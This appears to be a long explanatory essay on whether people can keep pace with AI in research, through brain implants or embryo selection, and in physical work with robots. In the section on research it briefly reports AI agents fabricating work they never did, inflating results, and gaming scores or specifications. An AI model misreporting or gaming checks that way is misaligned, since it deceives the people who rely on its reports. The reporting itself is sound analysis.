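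Automated laboratories can be very fast, but their speed is hard to compare with people's. *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (Delgado-Licona et al., 2025) describes a system that collected at least ten times as much data as earlier automated systems by measuring reactions continuously while the conditions changed. That figure compares the system with other machines, not with people, and it counts measurements, which are worth much less than discoveries.

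*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that robots in Berkeley had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) argued that none of them was new. The automated system was much better at mixing and heating powders than at interpreting the X-ray patterns used to identify the products. Human chemists found the problem, but only after publication. A faster laboratory produces more results that people have to check in this way.

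Current agents have the same weakness when they write scientific papers. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked scientists at US national laboratories for unpublished ideas for continuing their own work, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The scientists listed conditions an acceptable follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

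### Does it depend on whether answers can be checked?

A popular explanation for these results is that AI does well where a computer can check the answer and people stay ahead elsewhere. Kapoor and his co-authors call this difference a "growing chasm". The table shows who did most of each step, except for judging significance, which people still did in nearly every case.

| Case | Question | Approach | Carrying out | Checking |
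|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October 2026 results | People | AI | AI | Software and people |
| Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis | People | AI | AI | AI, then people |
| Computer-checked versions of old proofs | People | People found the proofs | AI | Software |
| Elliptic curve records | People | People, in 2006 | AI-assisted search | Software can do it |
| Epoch's training method test | People | AI, with little success | AI | People |
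| The two rejected papers | People | AI, with little success | AI | People |
| *Robin*'s search for a treatment | People | AI | People | AI and people |

The broad pattern fits the explanation, but several details don't. The models did badly on Epoch's test even though it had a numerical score. Perhaps a score helps much less when it is noisy and takes a lot of computing to get. Lean can check a finished formal proof with little computing, and the result is the same every time. Epoch's models had to train another model to check a training method, and the score depended partly on luck.

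A different kind of AI research supports this view. Programmers compete to train a small image-recognition program as quickly as possible, and each attempt takes so little computing that the testers could run every entry 200 times. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, an online write-up, reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly improved an existing method by adjusting its settings, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. So on a task where attempts could be scored easily and reliably, models went from adjusting existing methods to inventing new ones within one generation.

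A problem can be hard even when a computer can check the answer, because a person or an AI still has to find an idea that works. OpenAI gave its model 4,000 problems and published nothing on more than nine in ten of them, although a computer could check a formal proof of any of them. The elliptic curve searches needed a human technique, even though a computer can confirm that a curve has the points that prove its rank.

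Open-ended work turned out to be easier to check than the explanation suggests. The AI reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found many of the faults that the experts found, but it was worse at ranking them and mixed the most damaging ones in with many minor complaints. It may also have been less perceptive than it looks, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have got the verdicts right too.

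It is also unclear how far success in mathematics will carry over to other work. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, pointed out that OpenAI had explained almost nothing about its methods. He thought the model might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might depend on clever use of Lean and have "no generality whatsoever". A fair test would give OpenAI's model the questions that Opus 4.8 failed, with the same experts grading its answers.

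### A lasting advantage or a gap that training will close?

The best argument that people will keep an advantage is that it's hard to train a model to choose good questions. The mathematician Lauren Williams told The Washington Post (2026) that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth. A computer could check the answer, but hardly anyone would care. Whether a question is worth asking depends on what people want to know and what they could do with the answer, which may take decades to become clear. Developers can't wait that long to train a model, so they use a quicker substitute, such as a reviewer's score. A model can learn to earn high scores without learning which questions matter. The inflated reports in Epoch's test and the invented work in *Into the Unknown* suggest that this danger is real.

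AI has so far been weak at choosing research questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly chose a question and turned it into a finished paper without research input from people. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline reviews for a workshop, but judged them not good enough for a main conference and rated their novelty low. Giving the agent one or two sentences about the research area changed the kind of work it produced, so a person who writes those sentences well may contribute a lot in very little time.

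But AI only needs to judge research as well as people do, and people judge it inconsistently. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. Researchers also learn slowly which questions matter, because each works on only a few projects, while a model could learn from the records of thousands.

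The stronger argument that training will close the gap relies on the AI reviewer. If it can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can reward a model for work the reviewer approves of, much as they can reward it for proofs that Lean accepts. Kirgis and colleagues consider this possible but say they can't establish how accurate the reviewer is. The lists of conditions in *Into the Unknown* also support the argument, because they put a scientist's judgement of an open-ended project into a form that a program can partly score. Writing such lists is useful work for experts now, but the lists could also help train the systems that replace them.

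It looks like training could reduce the failures in the rejected papers. The agents gave up too early, left money unspent and didn't act on good criticism. Avoiding these mistakes doesn't require knowledge that only people have. Companies can create many research tasks that take a few days each and reward the agents that explore longer and recover from mistakes. Since February, AI has also taken over much of the writing and checking of mathematics, although this is weaker evidence about fields where checks are expensive.

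People will probably keep choosing the questions for longer, partly because they are the ones who want the answers. But a customer can choose a question without doing any of the research, and choosing takes few people. OpenAI drew up one list of about 4,000 problems, and a model worked through it. If other fields come to work this way, a few people could choose the questions for an enormous amount of research, and most of today's researchers would have to contribute in some other way.

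Researchers could use the problems that the model failed to solve to measure what mathematicians add. They could give half of the problems to mathematicians working with the same model, and spend the same amount of money on letting the model try the other half alone. If the teams solved many more, the mathematicians would be worth including. None of the studies described here made that comparison, so they are much better evidence of which steps people still do than of whether AI needs people to do them.

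## Could implants or genetic enhancement let people keep pace?

In the partnerships described so far, the AI kept improving while the people stayed much the same. Human enhancement might let people improve too. Its supporters mainly propose faster links between brains and computers, and better brains. Some people with paralysis already use such links, but the fastest of them is only slightly quicker than a healthy person with a mouse. Genetic selection could probably raise intelligence a little, but the first people to benefit would start work around 2050.

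### The hope of a faster link

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain implants. He explained that fingers are too slow, so people need a connection to the brain with high bandwidth (the amount of information it can carry per second) to become "symbiotic with AI" (quoted in Zheng and Meister, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, 2024).

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher who has long predicted that people will merge with machines, makes a similar case. He thinks smartphones slow people's access to AI, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, which wants people to inhale tiny charged particles that would travel to the brain. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Subsense has tested parts of the system on mice,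 and the cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has a different reason for wanting a merger. In *The Merge* (2017), he called it "probably our best-case scenario" because two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict. He wanted people and AI to be on one team. This safety argument could be right even if merged people were no better at their jobs. Altman also used "merge" very loosely. He thought the merge had already begun with phones and social media, and that it might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot.

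Altman later co-founded Merge Labs to build brain-computer interfaces. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* describes the aim as a natural way for anyone to work with AI, with much higher bandwidth. The company raised $252 million in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors across Silicon Valley expect people to be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains to take advantage of AI. Competition could compel people to get implants, but only if implants made them noticeably better at their work, which depends on whether the link between brain and computer is what slows them down.

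### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,024 possibilities.

Their main example is a good typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. An average word has about five characters, so the typist presses ten keys a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.7 bits. But English is very predictable, and most readers could finish a word like "keybo" without help. Allowing for this, each character carries only about one bit:

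2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Expert typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down drastically when they have to copy random letters.

Zheng and Meister argue that finger speed isn't the main limit, citing tasks in which people take in information before they have to move. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor must absorb about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which contains about 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. In an interview for The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister concluded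 that neither the fingers nor the voice is a tight bottleneck.

"About ten" is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister collected rates ranging from about 5 bits per second for pressing the right button when a light comes on to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Reading is 28 to 45, and one study of 17 languages put speech at 39. Zheng and Meister think the speech figure is too high because it doesn't account for much of the predictability of language. Even if the higher figures are right, they don't strengthen the case for implants, because people reach those speeds with ordinary eyes and voices.

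Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that a faster link would let people convey far more of their thoughts. In their view, people feel that their inner life is far richer than anything they can express because they could think any of about a thousand things in the next second, even though they can think only one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he might as well use a telephone.

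In most work with AI, sending the instructions takes little of the total time. Suppose a researcher dictates 160 words in a minute, and the AI then works for three hours. An implant that sent the same words ten times as fast would save 54 seconds, or about 0.5% of the total time. Deciding what to ask for probably took much longer than a minute, and the implant would not speed that up. A faster link would help more when a person has to react continuously, as in steering a robot.

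### An implant maker's reply

The most detailed reply is *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Matt Angle of Paradromics. Angle largely accepts the estimate, even though his company makes brain implants. He puts the limit at below 50 bits per second across many kinds of task, and writes that this seems to overturn the idea that a better connection could let people exceed their limits. He calculates that if a device could read everything a person wanted to do, a modem from 1959 could transmit it.

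Angle still defends implants that record a great deal of data, partly because an implant may have to record a lot of brain activity to find the few bits that express a decision. Similarly, a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, although the plate contains only a few characters.

His other reason is that people care about how they do things as well as the result. Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralysed people could simply tell a robot to give them a sip of beer. Angle replies that many of them want to move the arm themselves, just as reading about the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it. This is a good argument for developing implants to improve patients' lives, but it gives employers no reason to expect more from a healthy worker who has one.

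Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* goes further and argues that people couldn't manage even simple daily tasks if their brains ran at 10 bits per second. It counts 14 groups of joints, gives each one ten possible positions, and samples them ten times a second. Each position takes 3.32 bits to describe, so the total is about 465 bits per second. But describing a movement takes far more information than choosing it. Someone who decides to walk to the door doesn't choose the angle of each knee ten times a second, because the brain and spinal cord handle that automatically. Zheng and Meister count only the differences that matter to the task, so the two figures measure different things.

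### What implants can do today

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. Its electrodes sit in the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns the movements he intends into movements of a cursor. Before the implant, he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. In *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine, Vance calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg and writes that AI would be fused into his brain, but the implant does less than that.

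Neuralink had 21 users in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by November. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that normally comes before an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuracle has got further in China, where it has the only approved implanted interface, as 钱 (2026) reported in *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否"弯道超车"* for the business news outlet Yicai.

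Implants have become much faster. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that three people in a 2017 study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. In October 2026, Neuralink announced that one of its users had reached 11.32 bits per second. Antipov (2026) explains in *Рекорд мозга* that the figure combines a person's speed and accuracy in selecting targets on a screen. Laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting, so comparisons between them are rough.

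| Who or what | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Best implant user in the 2017 study | 3.7 |
| Healthy people using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Good typist with a keyboard | 10 |
| Neuralink's record, October 2026 | 11.32 |
| Speaker giving a talk at a comfortable pace | 13 |

The record tripled in nine years, growing about 13% a year. A healthy person who matched the new record would select targets 13% to 40% faster than with a mouse, but would need brain surgery. Popular Science also reports that, after Neuralink's second operation, Musk predicted its users would beat the world record by orders of magnitude within years. The best result so far is very close to the rate that Zheng and Meister predicted. If someone used an implant to make choices at 50 or 100 bits per second, that would cast serious doubt on Zheng and Meister's prediction.

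Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for the company's own implant. The benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, so it doesn't show that a person can make decisions at that speed.

Speech and typing implants have made the biggest difference to people's lives. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a participant who typed up to 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements. That is about 1.8 bits per second, calculated as for a typist. Constantin's (2026) *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. He used a speech implant independently for two years and works full time. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that its first participant had talked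 to her grandchildren on the phone through its implant.

The implants help these people enormously. A man who could barely communicate can now do a job, and progress in AI doesn't make his own voice less valuable to him. But the implant restores an ability that his colleagues already have. The results come from people who had lost movement or speech, and neither Neuralink nor Merge Labs has shown that an implant helps a healthy person do anything better. Merge Labs is still in an early research phase, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*.

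### Bostrom's objections, twelve years on

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought implants were an unlikely route to superhuman thinking. *SRG 4*, notes from an online reading group on the book, lists his reasons: surgery carries substantial health risks, the eyes and other existing channels for information are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. He also doubted that people could download knowledge directly from one another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

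Health risks are the objection that engineers are most likely to overcome. Subsense and Merge Labs hope to avoid surgery, and Neuralink uses a robot to insert its electrodes. Patients also face a commercial risk. Zheng and Meister describe companies that put electrodes into blind people's eyes to restore their sight. All the patients remained legally blind, and the main companies went out of business and left them with abandoned hardware.

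The same history supports Bostrom's second objection, that a healthy person can get most of what an implant promises from devices outside the skull. A computer that describes a scene aloud was already practical in 2018, and it reaches the brain through the ears. A search engine provides perfect recall, and a phone does fast arithmetic. An implant would give the same answers, though it might save the seconds it takes to ask, which could matter to someone who asks hundreds of times a day.

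The third objection is the most important, because it would hold even if implants were safe and cheap. Zheng and Meister argue that people can follow only one train of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. Jon Edwards would have received his chess engines' evaluations sooner through a faster link, but he could still have thought about only one at a time.

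This objection is uncertain because nobody knows why thought is so slow. Researchers have simulated a simple decision with a circuit of about 2,000 neurons. The prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, has about a billion, so it ought to have room for many decisions at once. If scientists found out what prevents this, they might be able to design an implant or a drug that helped people think about several things in parallel. That would improve human thinking itself, not just how quickly people can control a computer. But it would first require a scientific breakthrough, which more electrodes alone won't provide.

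### When the machine part does most of the thinking

Some people expect humans to merge with AI gradually, as Altman did. On this view, a person keeps adding better AI to their own mind, so the combination always includes the best AI and keeps up with it. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* expresses hope for an accelerated fusion of people and machines so that humanity can keep its grasp on the world.

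A cyborg might well keep pace even if its human part does not. Suppose the brain and the machine each do half of the thinking at first, and the machine's output doubles every year. After ten years, the brain would do about 0.1% of the thinking. A commenter on *SRG 4* argued that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first commenter agreed, but argued that the AI's abilities would go unused without human initiative.

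A merged person is still contributing if the results would get worse when the machine part worked alone. Even a small contribution from the brain can matter, since a single idea can decide the result, as Edwards's did in chess. If the results wouldn't get worse, the AI is doing all the useful work, and a competitor could run the same AI without a person. Implanting the AI wouldn't make that person any more productive than using it on an ordinary computer.

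Information theory gives a way to measure the decline. If an AI has to choose between two plans and can't tell which one its user would prefer, the user's answer supplies one bit of information. If the AI can predict the user's choice with 99% reliability, the answer supplies only 0.08 bits on average. Implants already depend on this kind of prediction. Neuralink has demonstrated a mode in which the cursor jumps to the target the software predicts the user wants, and the typing implant uses a language model to clean up its output. Better prediction makes these devices faster and easier to use, but it also means less of the result comes from the brain.

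The remaining 0.08 bits might still be valuable, because if the AI is wrong once in 100 times about something as serious as a medical treatment, the user will want to be asked. But the user would then be acting as a customer rather than contributing usefully to the thinking.

Some critics object to the merger itself. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even Altman's good outcome would mean the disappearance of humanity. His defenders could reply that people have always changed, and that a gradual change everyone welcomed would not be a loss. This dispute is about what people should want to become, and neither answer would show that the biological part of a merged person stays useful.

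### Choosing among embryos

Biological enhancement targets the brain's own limits, so it avoids the main objection to implants. Its milder forms are already available. *SRG 4* mentions better nutrition, including iodine for people who lack it, and supplements such as creatine. One independent researcher told the group that he wouldn't be surprised if creatine gave healthy people three IQ points. That would be a small gain, since IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15. Bostrom doubted that drugs would achieve much more, but he thought genetic technology might eventually produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

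The simplest genetic method is embryo selection. A couple creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory estimates each embryo's future IQ from its genes, and the couple implants the one with the highest estimate. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, calculates the expected gains.

| Selection | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
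| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for five generations | Less than 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for ten generations | Less than 130 |

The first four figures come from a simple multiplication. Among ten embryos, the one with the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the estimates for one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and 1.54 × 7.5 gives 11.5. Creating ten times as many embryos adds only about seven points, because extreme results are rare.

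The assumption of 7.5 points is very demanding, because it requires a genetic test that explains half of all the variance in IQ. Siblings share much of their DNA, so the genetic variance among one couple's embryos is only about half of that in the whole population. If a test explains a share s of the variance in IQ, its estimates for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 15 × √(s/2), which is 7.5 points when s is 0.5. The best studies that *SRG 4* cited in 2014 explained 1% or 2%. At 2%, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 2.3 points.

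Genetic tests have improved since then, but they are still far from 50%. Karavani, Carmi and colleagues calculated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that selection would gain about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. In 2022, Okbay and colleagues used data from about three million people to build a genetic score that explained 12% to 16% of the variance in years of education. The score predicts education rather than IQ, and about half of its association with education disappeared once the researchers accounted for the parents' genes. Parents also influence their children through the home they provide, which doesn't depend on which of their embryos they choose.

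As a rough estimate, if a test explained 15% of the variance in IQ and worked equally well within families, the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 points. If its effect within families were half as strong, the gain would be about 3. Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos, so they would gain less. A gain of 3 to 6 points wouldn't help much in competition with an AI that improves every few months.

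The effect on a whole society could be larger, because a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of exceptional people. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 1 person in 740 scores above 145. If the average rose by 10 points, about 1 in 100 would. But nearly everybody would have to use the technology to raise the average that much. If 1% of parents used it, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 6%.

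The largest gains in the table need many generations, and five generations would take ordinary families more than a century. Bostrom discussed a shortcut called iterated embryo selection, in which scientists would make eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos, combine them into new embryos, and repeat. This would fit many rounds of selection into one human generation. Scientists would first have to learn to do it reliably and safely with human cells, and the resulting child would still take years to grow up.

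### A generation is a long time

A child conceived in 2027 wouldn't reach 22, about the age when a scientist starts a research career, until around 2050. Better genetic tests and more embryos can't shorten this delay. Adults could use drugs and implants immediately, but so far these offer healthy people very little.

Even a long cyborg period may end before a child born through embryo selection finishes studying. Krier forecasts that it will end between 2036 and 2046. Embryo selection would help people keep pace only if AI improved much more slowly than either side expects.

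The delay would recur with each generation of enhanced people. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on. A commenter on *SRG 4* applied the argument to an "ultraintelligent person" who could improve people. The logic is similar, but each round would take more than 20 years, while an AI company can release several generations of models in that time. Another commenter noted that even someone far cleverer than the best mathematicians of the past couldn't be an expert in every field at once, because study takes time. An AI's owner, however, can give every copy the same knowledge immediately.

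### Reasons to pursue enhancement anyway

Enhancement may be worth pursuing for other reasons. Writing for The Conversation, Bostrom agreed that it would not let people keep up with machines, because a machine can process far more information than even an enhanced brain. He thought it would make machines overtake us sooner, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favoured it because he wanted more competent people to build and oversee the first such machines, even if they arrived somewhat earlier.

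This argument depends on timing. Bostrom cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. A child conceived when his book came out would have started a research career around 2037, 13 years before that date. A child conceived in 2027 would start around 2050, with no time to spare even if the survey forecast proved right. Many people now forecast a much earlier date, in which case the transition would be over before the child could take part.

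It is also uncertain whether smarter people would manage the transition better. One commenter on *SRG 4* objected that they could also come up with more dangerous ideas. Much would depend on whether they worked on making AI more powerful, which would speed up the transition, or on finding ways to test AI for hidden dangers, which would make it safer. However, a few smarter people would probably speed up AI research less now than in 2014, when Bostrom accepted that drawback, because AI now does a growing part of the research.

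Yudkowsky and Soares also support enhancement for reasons other than keeping up, but in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they say it is no substitute for halting AI development. Their position is consistent, but it requires governments to hold AI back for as long as enhancement takes.

The delays that AI companies have discussed are far too short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. It would take 93 to 140 such waits to cover the roughly 8,400 days between 2027 and 2050. If a much stronger model would otherwise appear every year, a 90-day wait before each new round would make five years of progress take a little over six.

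A wait of that length could be very useful for testing a model and learning what it does well and badly, but embryo selection would need a halt of more than 20 years to matter. During that halt, AI would stay roughly as it was at the start, so ordinary people could keep contributing whatever it lacked, even without enhancement.

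## How long will industry need human hands?

A company can copy a program in seconds, but it has to build each robot from physical parts, and today's robots are much clumsier than people. People could therefore stay useful for physical work in factories, mines and power stations long after AI overtakes them at thinking. Their jobs might be very different from today's, though, because they could end up doing manual work planned by an AI.

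### When could AI manage without people?

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars. They discuss when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI and robots could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. Cotra's test is to imagine that a plague kills everyone. Self-sufficient AI would keep its power stations running and replace parts as they wore out. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon and make chips.

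Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within 10 years. In January 2026, Cotra had written that it might do so within five. Lee thinks the chance of this happening within 20 years is less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines milestones by what would happen to a sector's output without its people, so these are not quite forecasts of when human hands will stop being useful.

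| Milestone | What would happen if all the people left |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would fall drastically, but machines could keep some production going |
| Parity | Output would fall, but by less than if all the AI left |
| Supremacy | Output would rise |

Barely self-sufficient AI has reached only the first milestone, and people stay useful until the last, so they could be useful for years after AI can survive without them. But AI becomes self-sufficient only when machines can do every job from mining to chip-making, and many of those jobs will stop needing people long before then.

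Lee is doubtful mainly because physical machines have repeatedly spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The robots, simple boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour, already worked. The company has grown a lot since, but most places still have no delivery robots. Lee suspects that thin profits and the need for repairs and human help held them back. Similarly, Waymo has working driverless taxis but will need years to replace most human taxi drivers.

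Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their AI rather than their hardware. If she is right, a big improvement in AI could quickly make many existing robots useful. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. This gives Cotra's view some support, because if a person can do a skilled job through a machine, the machine's hardware must be good enough for that job.

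### What robots can already do

*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes Google DeepMind's test of its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on working car production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoid robots took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. One AI model tracked the overall job while another controlled the arms and hands.

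Lee had given a very similar job as an example of what people would still do. He said that in most factories a simple fixed robot can do 90% of a task, and a person only has to set the box of parts beside it. The Mercedes-Benz trial suggests that robots are starting to take over this work. But Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made or whether they kept up with the line's normal speed, so the trial doesn't show that they were worth using.

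If a robot has a 96% chance of placing each part correctly, it has only a 44% chance of placing 20 in a row without a mistake, so somebody has to notice and fix the errors. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

Other results show quick but uneven progress. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, while the earlier model it was compared with never managed either. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that in July 2026 the previous generation could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time, and that it tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts.

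General-purpose language models can now control robots. Binder notes that they run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and that hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots. This partly supports Cotra's view that progress in AI carries over to robots, but better control doesn't stop a robot's motors from wearing out.

### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

Screwing in a bulb is harder than unscrewing one partly because people have to line up the threads, which they do mostly by feel. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks touch is what humanoid robots mainly lack. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fumbles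 repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks argues that robots can't learn dexterity without touch data, and that nobody knows how to collect it. Engineers spent decades finding ways to capture and store sound and images before AI learned to recognise speech and label pictures, but they have no comparable technology for touch. Most companies train their robots on videos of people working, or on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. Neither contains much information about force or touch, so collecting more of them would not fill the gap.

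Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people and more cheaply within decades. He thinks even the first profitable use of humanoids with minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His own company sells warehouse robots on wheels, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but he has also been building humanoids since 1992.

The best reply is that many jobs need less touch than people use when doing them. Binder notes that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Factories can also change the job to suit the robot, for example by mounting a drill on its arm so it doesn't have to grip a handle. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs.

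The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light the match, though she had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice. A robot working around the clock would work 8,760 hours a year, while a person works about 2,000, so a robot that took four times as long over each task would still do slightly more in a year. This wouldn't help on a fast production line, or where fumbling breaks things. That suggests a poor sense of touch will delay robots much more in some jobs than in others.

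Brooks's argument is also fairly easy to test. His colleague Benjie Holson has listed 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off their own hands. If robots trained mainly on video learned to do these tasks in ordinary homes, Brooks would be wrong about the data they need.

### Building enough robots

Even perfect robots would replace few people until factories had made millions of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière consider this trend unreliable because it starts from such a small number. Most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work.

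An example shows why the doubling time matters so much. If factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year, annual output will reach 320,000 after five years and about 10 million after ten. It will pass 100 million after a little more than 13 years, because growing 10,000-fold takes 13.3 doublings.

| Time for output to double | Time to grow from 10,000 to 100 million a year |
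|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 years |
| 1 year | 13.3 years |
| 2 years | 26.6 years |

Lee expects that going from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots will take 10 to 20 years. Annual doubling would fit that estimate well, and it would not rule out Cotra's forecast. If output doubled every year from 16,000 in 2025, factories would have made about 33 million humanoids by the beginning of 2036. Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI currently takes tens of millions of people, so 33 million robots could be just enough for her forecast, but only if nearly all of them still worked and could do what those people do. Robots made before the AI was good enough might need new hands as well as new software.

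The number of working robots depends as much on how long they last as on how many are made. Once production is steady, it equals the yearly output multiplied by the average working life in years. At 100 million a year, robots that lasted five years would give a fleet of 500 million. If they wore out after a week, only about 2 million would be working. Lee thinks today's humanoids are far from matching the durability of the human body, since a person can work for decades and a cut finger heals by itself. He gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has ground down. Repairing it would cost less than replacing it, but a person or a machine would have to do the repair.

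Some parts could also run short. Humanoids need precise gears called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of reducers would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other product used them. That is only five doublings above 2025 humanoid production. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, so Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West.

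They also estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. Three years later, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly feasible, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These estimates assume that humans run the expansion, so very capable AI might speed it up. Politics could slow it down. Companies can expand production fastest in China, but The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots.

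Ten million robots a year would still be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. Even if capable robots appeared in 2027, most people who work with their hands would probably not compete directly with one before the early 2030s, though specialised machines might affect them sooner.

### Scattered jobs and unwritten knowledge

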